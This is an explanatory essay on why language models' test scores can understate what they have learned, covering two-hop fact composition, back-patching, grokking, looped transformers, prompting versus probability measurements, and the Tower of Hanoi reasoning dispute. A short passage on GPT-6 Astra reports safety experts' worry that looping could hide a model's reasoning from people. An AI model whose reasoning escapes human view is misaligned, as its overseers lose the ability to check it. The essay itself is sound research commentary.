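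In these cases, Meng and colleagues removed pieces of each document and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The document about the bridge accounted for at least a third of the total effect, so the models were using information from it that they couldn't report. The compositionality gap excludes such cases because it counts only questions whose parts the model answers correctly.

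### Bridge entities that arrive too late

When a model does combine two facts, researchers can sometimes trace the steps. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal features for Texas in the path from "Dallas" to "Austin", and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so a model can use both routes at once. Yavuz describes similar work by Arora and colleagues, who found small groups of neurons that encode the steps from city to state to capital and used them to change a model's answer.

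Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied why this route sometimes fails. They took six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and compared questions that each model answered correctly with ones it got wrong despite knowing both facts. To reduce the effect of shortcuts, they dropped any question that the model could answer with a part missing, such as when it completed "The spouse of *Imagine* is" with "Yoko Ono".

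One suspected cause is timing. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, and each has its own weights. Suppose a model identifies John Lennon as the performer of *Imagine* at layer 12, but only layers 5 to 10 can look up his spouse. The model then has both facts but can no longer use the first to look up the second.

To find out when the bridge appeared, they copied the internal state at "Imagine" into a separate prompt that led the model to describe what the state represented. If the model then described John Lennon, the state contained the bridge. They recovered the bridge in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly from early layers. The answer appeared later, at the last word of the question.

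The evidence on timing is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. It also appeared later for wrong answers in three other models, though by only 0.2 layers in one of them. In the remaining two models, it appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers.

The better evidence comes from a causal intervention called back-patching, which takes an internal state from a later layer, puts it into an earlier layer at the same word, and lets the model continue from there. The model can then use its early layers again, with the bridge already worked out. Back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the models had got wrong, depending on the model and the word patched.

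These figures probably overestimate how many failures are due to timing. Biran and colleagues counted a question as rescued if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so some patches could produce the right answer by luck. They could measure how often this happens by trying the same number of patches with states from unrelated questions. The intervention is also not yet a practical way to improve a model, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

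A model can also end up giving the bridge as its answer. For a question whose bridge was Simba and whose answer was Scar, Yavuz replaced the values of 12 neurons with their values from "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The model then answered "Simba". The same method made Qwen3-1.7B begin its answer with the bridge in 9 of 11 chains, while replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did. Part of the effect was disruption, since values from unrelated chains also made the right answer less probable. The experiment shows that a small change can turn a correct answer into the models' usual error, but not that the same neurons cause that error in ordinary use.

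### Facts that only some layers can use

Researchers can't tell which facts a pretrained model had to combine during training. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training an 8-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. Their example of the task is to work out when Barack's wife was born from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964".

The network trained on 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. Its two-hop examples used 95% of these facts, and the other 5% appeared only on their own.

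After about 14,000 training steps, the network had learned its training examples almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new combinations had never exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on new combinations of the 95% rose to nearly 100%. Generalisation that comes long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking. As with COGS, an experimenter who stopped when the training scores levelled off would have badly underestimated what the network could learn.

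Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the network has to store. A network that memorises everything must store the 40,000 facts and every two-hop training example (273,600 in one setting). A network that composes needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items, because it looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. Training penalised large weights, which favours the solution that stores less in the long run. Consistent with this, the network generalised sooner when there were more two-hop examples per fact, but simply adding entities and facts made no difference.

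The network never learned to combine the 5% of facts it had seen only by themselves, even after 2 million steps. The two copies explain this too, because training pushes the network to store a fact in its upper layers only if that fact is the second hop of some training example.

A different task supports this account. When the network compared two people's ages, it could use facts that had never appeared in a comparison during training. It can look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers, so it doesn't need a second copy of any fact.

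Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) and varied the two hops separately. In the table, a practised fact is one of the 95% used in two-hop examples, and an isolated fact is one the network saw only by itself. The last column is for a network, described below, that uses its layers twice.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Network that reuses layers |
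|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Almost perfect | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

An isolated fact therefore caused serious difficulty only when it was the second hop. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues first used the logit lens to locate the bridge. By layer 5, the bridge was clearly visible at the word for the first relation ("wife" in the example). After layer 5, the final answer began to appear at the word for the second relation.

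Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the network represented a bridge the same way whichever fact it came from. For example, Michelle is both Barack's wife and the author of *Becoming*. If the network has a single representation of Michelle, a state taken from the fact about the book should still work when swapped into the question about Barack's wife. They made swaps like this at layer 5 and checked whether the network still answered correctly.

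Early in training, the swaps usually didn't work. Swaps with states from practised facts began to work later, at about the same time as the network started to answer new questions made of practised facts. Swaps with states from isolated facts began to work later still, when the network also started to answer questions whose first hop was an isolated fact. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the network was relying on it. These results are good evidence that the first hop worked even for isolated facts, and that the failure was in the upper layers.

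When the network learns "Michelle was born in 1964" as an isolated fact, its lower layers find 1964 and its upper layers only turn it into an output. In the two-hop question, the upper layers receive Michelle and "was born in" and have to find 1964 themselves, which they have never had to do for isolated facts.

A simple linear formula predicted the final state from the state at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. This fits the account but doesn't prove it, because the poor fit could have other causes. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on isolated facts, presenting each fact as a pair of internal states instead of words. This training contained no two-hop questions, but accuracy still rose substantially on those with an isolated second hop.

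They conclude that the upper layers learned to map an entity to an output rather than to reason about it. This is too strong as a general description, since the same layers find the second fact when it is a practised one. More accurately, these layers can't use the isolated facts in this way.

Something similar may happen in large models that learn new facts late. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they had learned from ordinary text. These successes are strong evidence of real composition, because the models can't have seen the invented subject with the answer before. A plausible reason for the difference is that ordinary text presents a fact in many settings, which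 gives a model more chances to store it where a second hop can use it.

### Reusing layers and changing the data

If the second hop can't reach facts stored in the lower layers, one remedy is to run those layers again. Zhang and colleagues trained a looped transformer, in which the top four layers share the weights of the bottom four. After the first pass finds Michelle, the second can look up her birth year with the weights the network uses to recall a single fact.

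This works only if the bridge's state resembles that of an ordinary input. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge's state at layer 5 with the same entity's state at layer 1 when it appears in the question. The cosine similarity was about zero in the standard network and 0.81 in the looped network.

Looping raised accuracy on isolated second facts from near chance to 97% when the first fact was practised and to 84% when it wasn't. On ordinary-language questions built from a public database, looped networks scored between 62% and 79% on isolated second facts, still far better than the standard network did on the invented facts.

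Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, overcame this failure without changing the architecture. They trained a standard 8-layer network on a smaller set of invented facts and included each fact a second time with an added placeholder token, which moved the fact's relation to the position that the second relation has in a two-hop question. The network eventually combined isolated facts perfectly, although none of them had appeared in a two-hop training example.

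They then removed parts of this training to see which ones mattered:

- If only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, the network couldn't combine them.
- If all the practised facts but only some of the isolated ones appeared in it, the network succeeded on only some of the isolated facts. In a larger version of the experiment, it didn't generalise to them at all.
- If there were no two-hop examples, the network couldn't combine even the practised facts.

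Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts connect the new format to what the network has learned about combining facts, and that the isolated facts then benefit because they share the format. This explanation fits the results, but they support it with accuracy scores and did not trace where the retrained network stores its facts. The experiment does show that a standard transformer can avoid the failure. As with modified subjects in COGS, an apparent limit of the architecture depended heavily on the form of the training data.

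A model can still score higher without combining the two facts. Venuto and Venuto discuss a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues, who trained networks to map each bridge entity to itself. This training also led to correct answers on new two-hop questions, but Lin and colleagues attributed them to a direct shortcut from the subject to the answer. The method failed on Venuto and Venuto's more complex data when the training contained no two-hop examples.

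### Frontier models without written steps

For several years, language models got better at multi-step problems mainly by writing out the steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning in a single pass through the layers. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer.)

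OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can clearly do more than earlier models without writing anything first. In September 2026, Subramani gave it and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and told them to answer immediately. According to OpenAI's interface, neither model used any hidden reasoning tokens. Four of the questions start from a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor, and the answer is the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. These four differ only in how they identify the city.

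| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The test was informal and didn't check whether the models knew each fact separately, so it doesn't measure the compositionality gap. But Astra surely knows where Einstein was born, and it could usually answer when the question named Ulm, so its drop from 62% to 20% looks like a failure to combine facts. Subramani estimates that when some of the facts are fairly rare, Astra can manage four or five hops and Sol two or three.

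*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra did even better on a test called n-hop lookup. Astra answered every question correctly, including those with ten hops, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The limit on Astra's unwritten reasoning therefore depends on what each hop requires as well as the number of hops.

Looping is one possible explanation, since Fortune (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer. Subramani suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers, which is how it helped in Zhang and colleagues' small networks. But Astra and Sol may differ in many other ways, and Subramani notes that OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence instead of looping. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka warns that the original report may be based on a misunderstanding of the technique, and that a larger model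 without loops could gain hidden computation in the same way. To test the explanation properly, OpenAI would have to train two models that differ only in whether they loop.

Some AI safety experts would rather models did not improve this way. They told Fortune they were worried that other companies would follow OpenAI and extend the technique until people could no longer see any of a model's reasoning steps.

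### Missing abilities and unreachable ones

The small networks lacked the ability to use an isolated fact as a second hop, although they could state the fact when asked directly and could combine other facts. Only different training or a different architecture enabled them to combine this one. Back-patching would probably not have helped the standard network, because its lower layers are adapted to entities in their input form, and the bridge's state at layer 5 had almost nothing in common with that form.

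By contrast, back-patching often works on pretrained models. It adds no components and changes no weights, so a rescued answer must come from facts and operations the model already has. This is close to the earlier standard for crediting a network with a hidden ability, which is that the network succeeds with its own weights once an obstacle is removed. The case is weaker because Biran and colleagues identified the successful pair of layers by checking which pair gave the right answer. If they chose the pair on one set of questions and it also worked on another, this would be much better evidence that the model had the ability but could not normally use it.

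Other failures may occur because the model doesn't combine two facts at all. It may go directly from a film to its director's birth year, without first identifying the director, and get the year wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick found weaker traces of the bridge when models were wrong, but little evidence that the missing bridge had caused the errors. The compositionality gap includes these failures along with those caused by bridges that arrive too late and facts that the upper layers can't use.

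How much of the gap counts as a lack of competence also depends on whether it is fair to test a model on a single pass through its layers. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed people pencil and paper when they argued that human grammar has no limit. By the same reasoning, a model that combines two facts when its layers run twice has the competence, and the single pass only limits its performance. That is the better description if we want to know what the model has learned. If we want to know how much it can work out without leaving a written trace, the single pass is the right test, and a model that fails it lacks that ability.

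## How can the way a model is questioned hide what it has learned?

The wording of a question can affect a model's score, and so can testing the model on a single pass through its layers. Millière and Rathkopf sort the auxiliary factors that can lower a language model's score into three kinds. The first is the demands of the task format, such as having to answer a question about grammar when the tester only wants to know whether the model follows the grammar. The second is a limit on how much computation the model can do before it answers. The third is interference inside the network, for instance from memorised answers that compete with a general method. Interference comes from training, but the first two arise during testing, so a tester can often remove them.

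People and animals can also fail a test despite having the ability it is meant to measure. An animal that recognises itself in a mirror may still ignore a mark on its face because it doesn't care about the mark. A student who can't solve a problem in her head may solve it at once with pen and paper.

### Probabilities and prompted answers

To test whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects, we could ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". We could also compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences, without asking it anything. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the model gives "has" a probability of 0.03 after "Every child" and "have" a probability of 0.001, and the other tokens have the same probabilities in both sentences, the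 first sentence is 30 times as probable.

To answer the question, the model also has to understand what we are asking, compare two sentences that are both in its input, and match the better one to the label "1" or "2".

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models. Three were versions of Google's Flan-T5 with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three were OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation. To test grammar, they used 735 pairs of sentences and worded the question in three ways. They also tested the models on predicting the last word of a sentence and on choosing the more plausible of two endings, as in "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview".

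Comparing probabilities gave the best scores in nearly every case. Models that scored above chance also did better when the question showed both sentences than when it showed one and asked whether it was good English. The less a task resembled predicting the next word, the less a model's answers agreed with its own probabilities.

These results matter because linguists have drawn strong conclusions from models' answers to prompts. Roni Katzir asked ChatGPT to compare sentences and argued from its answers that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. He held that a model's mistakes directly reflect its competence. A person who misreads a sentence can recover with more time, he argued, but extra time doesn't help a language model. Hu and Levy reply that a model's probabilities may contain a distinction that doesn't appear in its answers. They suggest treating the probabilities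 as the model's competence and the prompted answers as its performance.

The reply undermines Katzir's inference, because a model that reliably ranks the better sentence higher must have some information that separates the two sentences. But a model could prefer "every child has" because the phrase is common rather than because it has learned a rule of grammar, so a high score based on probabilities needs as much scrutiny as any other.

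*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) argues that even probabilities understate what models have learned. The researchers trained probes to tell acceptable from unacceptable sentences using the internal states of three models, each in a base and a chat version. On syntax, the probes scored 97% and the prompted answers 56.1%, with the probabilities in between. The paper suggests treating the probes' results as the ground truth about competence.

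That conclusion is too strong, because the probes learned from labelled examples and the other two methods did not. As a control, the researchers replaced each sentence's internal state with a random vector. This control would detect a probe that had memorised particular sentences, but not one that had learned which words tend to appear in unacceptable sentences. More usefully, probes did about equally well on base and chat versions of the models, while the chat versions gave much better answers when prompted about grammar. Training a model to follow instructions seems to have made it better at taking the test without teaching it much more grammar.

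### Why smaller models lose more

Developmental psychologists have found that a demanding test format lowers younger children's scores the most. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same pattern in 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tested four abilities, each with a less demanding and a more demanding method, and checked whether the gap between the two scores was smaller in larger models.

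| Ability | Less demanding | More demanding | Smaller gap in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing number patterns | Choose from given answers | Produce the answer | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Choose from given answers | Produce the answer | Not significantly |
| Predicting a passage's last word | Measure the word's probability | Ask what comes next | Yes (p = 0.005) |
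| Judging grammar | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Ask which sentence is better | Yes (p = 0.046) |

One number pattern has the rows "593 892 197", "847 143 542" and "122 527", and the model has to complete the last row. The answer is 823. In each row, the middle digit stays the same, the first digits are 5, 8 and 1 in some order, and the last digits are 3, 2 and 7 in some order. In a typical problem with a tempting wrong answer, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people say $3.

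Hu and Frank also tested a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo, at ten points during its training. On number patterns and word prediction, the model did well earlier in training when tested with the less demanding method. The choice of test therefore partly determines when a model seems to acquire an ability.

Some of the gap on number patterns could come from guessing, because Hu and Frank did not subtract the score that guessing would get. A model that has learned nothing about the patterns will sometimes choose the right answer by luck but will almost never produce it, so weak models will have a large gap even without hidden ability. The grammar test avoids this problem, since guessing gives 50% with either method, but its result is the weakest of the three significant ones. Two of the five model families were near chance at every size when the question was put in words. Word prediction is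 the best evidence that the format itself hurts small models.

All 13 were base models, which developers had not yet trained to answer questions. The gaps are probably smaller in chatbots, as He and colleagues' results suggest for grammar.

### Training for people, none for models

Comparisons with people are unfair if only the people learn how the test works. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case with nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets is holding are rusty". Here, "is" has to agree with "man", although "cabinets" comes between them, and "are" has to agree with "keys", although "man" is closer. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this kind.

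Andrew Lampinen replied that the people and the models had been tested under different conditions. The people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no explanation or examples. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

Adding the examples didn't change the models' weights, and a few examples can't teach English agreement from scratch, so the models must already have learned most of what they needed. But the examples may have done more than explain the task. If they closely resembled the test sentences, the models could have copied the pattern. People could have done the same with their training, so the second comparison is fairer than the first but less informative about what either group could do without help.

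### Is counting part of an analogy?

It is not always clear whether a test's demand is separate from the ability the test is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about analogies between strings of letters. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places forward in the alphabet. In 2023, Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or exceeded average human scores on new analogy problems, including some of this kind.

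Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet. If the new order begins P G T A M K R D S F and PGT becomes PGM, then KRD should become KRF. The models did worse on these problems, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Their argument is somewhat persuasive, since someone who has grasped the relation should be able to apply it in any alphabet.

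Webb and colleagues answered that the new problems require counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which language models do badly unless they can run code. On this view, the models failed at counting rather than at analogy. People must track positions too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet, which may make the task easier for them.

Millière and Rathkopf propose that a demand is auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system other than the ones that explain its successes. This criterion is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing how the model solves the ordinary problems. An easier, behavioural check is to ask the model which letter comes two places after D in the new alphabet and score only the analogies for which it gets this right, much as the compositionality gap is measured only on questions whose parts the model can answer. If the model still fails, an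 inability to count in the new alphabet does not explain the failure.

### How written steps add computation

Katzir's claim that more time doesn't help a language model is true of a single pass. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a model with 32 layers can do at most 32 rounds of computation before it has to produce a token. It can do many things at once within a round, but if each step of a problem needs the result of the step before, the model will run out of layers when the problem is long enough. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal showing that transformers can't solve many sequential problems in one pass.

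A chain of thought avoids this limit. Suppose a model has to find z from b = 8, q = b and z = q. Once it has written "q = 8", those tokens become part of its input, and it can use all its layers again for the next step. Back-patching is similar, but it moves an internal state from a late layer to an early one, while a chain of thought carries the result as text.

Telling a model to "think step by step" can substantially improve its answers. The instruction contains no hint about the solution and doesn't change the model's weights, so the improvement is good evidence that the model could already carry out the steps.

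A model can also do the extra computation without writing it out in words. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can run some of its layers repeatedly before it answers. In an example that Millière and Rathkopf reproduce, someone putting glow sticks in jars needs larger jars, and the model has to work out what was too big. After a few rounds it preferred the wrong answer, "jars", but after more rounds it preferred the correct one, "glow sticks". A tester who allowed only the first few rounds would have underestimated the model.

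### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, so these models should cope well with problems that have many steps. At Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested this with four puzzles that they could make larger or smaller:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
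- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping forward. With n of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The reasoning models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They did no better than ordinary models on the smallest puzzles, and sometimes did worse. They did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds of model scored about zero on large ones. Claude was almost perfect at Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but its accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. In River Crossing, models mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only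 11 moves.

Two other results seemed especially damaging. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* treated the results as new support for the view that even reasoning models can't reason reliably beyond what they were trained on.

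### Which objections held up

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. The clearest fault was in River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included these unsolvable puzzles and marked every answer wrong. They limited the revised version to fewer than six pairs. Lawsen's objection was correct, but it does not explain the failures at three pairs.

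Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long for the models to write out. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move. Its last two columns show how often a solver would finish without a mistake if it got each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time and mistakes were independent.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | No mistakes at 99% per move | No mistakes at 99.9% per move |
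|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | About 0% | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | About 0% | About 0% |

Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens, enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12. Accuracy collapsed at eight disks, where a solution would easily have fitted, so the limit can't explain the collapse. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. One model had broken off its list "to avoid making this too long". Such misjudgment may explain some short answers, but it doesn't explain the wrong moves, the first of which typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks.

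A later experiment also counts against the objection about length. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position of the disks. No answer had to be long, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks.

Lawsen asked four models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models had therefore learned the method in some form, but they may have memorised the program, which is a common exercise. The program also leaves all the moves to a computer, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can produce them itself, which is where models had failed before.

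Shojaee and colleagues found that giving the models the method made no difference, which suggests that the models had already learned it and that the difficulty lay in carrying it out. The researchers consider this a more general weakness in following logical steps, because the result was the same for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle.

Lawsen's last objection was that the instructions for Blocks World required the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution. The marking accepted any valid solution, but this wasn't in the instructions. The criticism is fair, but Lawsen didn't test how much the requirement lowered the scores.

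### Small errors and sudden collapse

Ordinary slips in carrying out the method don't explain the collapse at either error rate in the table. If the models got 99% of moves right, their accuracy with five disks should have been well below perfect, and if they got 99.9% right, it should have stayed high with eight.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation in which errors build up instead of occurring independently. At each step of a repetitive task, a model should attend to only a few tokens. They propose that it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones, and that these small errors add up until a wrong token becomes the most likely output. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task c, the noise rate r, and the number of directions in which errors can push the output. With two directions, it reduces to

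accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. So accuracy can stay near 100% and then fall steeply, even though the model's method never changes.

To test this on Tower of Hanoi, they kept the puzzle at 10 disks and asked for only the first c moves. They labelled the disks in random order, so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution, and gave the models a rule for choosing which disk to move. The rule is to write the move's number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, for example, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c increased, and the formula fitted the results well.

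The formula also fitted most of the other results, which came from eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts. This is limited support, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of decline. A multiplication experiment is better evidence. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash write numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place. Such labels should help if the trouble is picking out the right digits. With them, Flash was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with an ordinary prompt. The polynomials may also have helped by leading Flash to work more carefully.

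Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance errors by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. Its accuracy still collapsed, and with eight disks it solved less than the 18.2% of puzzles it had solved when choosing tokens randomly. This shows that the random choice of tokens didn't cause the collapse. But the result is compatible with Raju and Netrapalli's explanation that the errors arise earlier, while the model computes the probabilities.

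Accumulated errors can't explain the models' trouble with River Crossing, where the solutions are short. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. When the boat holds four, one pair can stay in it and take the others across one pair at a time. No actor is ever separated from their agent, and the solver only has to repeat this routine for 197 crossings. When the boat holds three, the pairs have to split up, and the rules allow few sequences of crossings. Here the models seem to have had trouble finding a solution at all, and none of Lawsen's objections explains why.

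### Later models and the use of code

The puzzle sizes at which accuracy collapsed in 2025 don't apply to newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine kinds of puzzle and found that GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview could solve much harder ones than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They still failed as the puzzles got harder, and sooner on puzzles with many constraints than on Tower of Hanoi. Stronger ones have since surpassed both models.

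*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests models on a task in which mistakes can't carry over from one step to the next. A hidden rule consists of many terms, each of which is true if certain inputs are all 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of the active terms are true. At each step, the model receives the correct earlier terms and new examples, and has to work out the next term. As the number of known terms grew, accuracy fell sharply in both small and frontier models, though later in the frontier models. When the models could write and run code, accuracy did not collapse in the same way.

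Koplow and colleagues attribute the collapse to increasing depth. But the model can evaluate each known term separately, so adding terms mostly adds exact calculation and doesn't lengthen the chain of results that depend on one another. The low scores are therefore better evidence of how reliably the models calculate than of whether they can combine steps.

Shojaee and colleagues banned tools, as a teacher bans software from an exam on integration, and that is right if we want to know how long a model can follow a rule by itself. But the scores with code should count if we want to know whether a model can formulate a general method. A program that works for any number of terms states such a method in a finite form, much as a grammar does. These rules were random, so the models can't have memorised the answers. Their success is therefore better evidence that they could formulate a general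 method than the Tower of Hanoi program is, even though they couldn't reliably carry it out without a computer.

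## Can training leave an ability in a model that ordinary prompts do not bring out?

A better prompt can remove an obstacle that the test creates, but not one inside the network. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a small transformer that was learning a general method of addition while memorised answers still dominated its output.

### Memorised answers that hide a general method

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where five hours after 9 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 numbers, where 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on new pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new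 pairs rose sharply to almost 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking, and Wang and colleagues also found it with two-hop questions.

The trained network adds by rotation. It turns each number into an angle, combines the angles for a and b, and scores each possible answer c by adding up terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The whole number k is a frequency, which sets how far each step of 1 moves around the circle. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, but with a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high still gets 0.998. With k = 35 the same answer gets −0.990, so the sum of the two terms is much lower for it than for the right answer. The network used five frequencies. When the researchers removed all five, its performance fell to chance, and when they removed the other frequencies instead, its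 performance improved slightly.

They used the five frequencies to measure two kinds of error in earlier versions of the network. Restricted loss is the error after removing all other frequencies from the network's output, so it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the error on training pairs after removing the five frequencies themselves, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

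| Passes through the data | Error on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls | The network memorises |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises | The general method forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | The memorised answers fade |

For about 8,000 passes, a general method was forming but the test score did not reflect it. Nanda and colleagues attribute the final change to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Once the general method works, the memorised answers no longer help but still require larger weights, so training removes them. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never generalised.

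Restricted loss is good evidence of interference because measuring it removes part of the output and adds no new component. But it was still falling when the test score rose, so the general method that the low score had hidden was unfinished and was also improving during the last phase.

The measure also depends on hindsight, because researchers need the finished network to know which frequencies to keep. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as typical of such measures. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same three phases when networks learned other mathematical operations. But nobody has a comparable measure for a large language model whose final method is unknown.

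### Unseen combinations in image models

An ability can also stay hidden because the network hasn't learned to connect its input to that ability. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. The input was a list of numbers specifying the colour and size.

They tracked training in what they call concept space, which has one axis for each concept. They used a classifier's judgements of the colour and size of the generated images to locate the network in this space. When asked for small blue circles, the network at first moved towards a combination it had seen, then later turned sharply towards the correct corner. The researchers suspected that it had gained the ability at this turn, and tested saved versions of the network in three ways.

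| Method | When the network produced small blue circles |
|---|---|
| Ordinary input | After about 8,000 training steps in some of the five runs, and not at all in the others |
| Exaggerated colour in the input, such as a stronger blue | After about 6,000 steps in every run |
| Adding a "blue" component to the internal vectors | After about 6,000 steps in every run |

Ordinary input therefore took about 2,000 steps longer to work, when it worked at all. Pushing the network towards blue gives it a hint, but the same push failed before about 6,000 steps, so the hint can't have supplied the whole ability. The researchers also put the input-processing module from a fully trained network into earlier versions, which then succeeded from about the same point. This suggests that the rest of training mainly connected the input to concepts the network could already combine.

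The lag was longer with photographs of celebrities. When a network was trained without pictures of women in hats, interventions on its internal states began to produce such pictures at around 500,000 steps, but ordinary input still didn't after 2 million.

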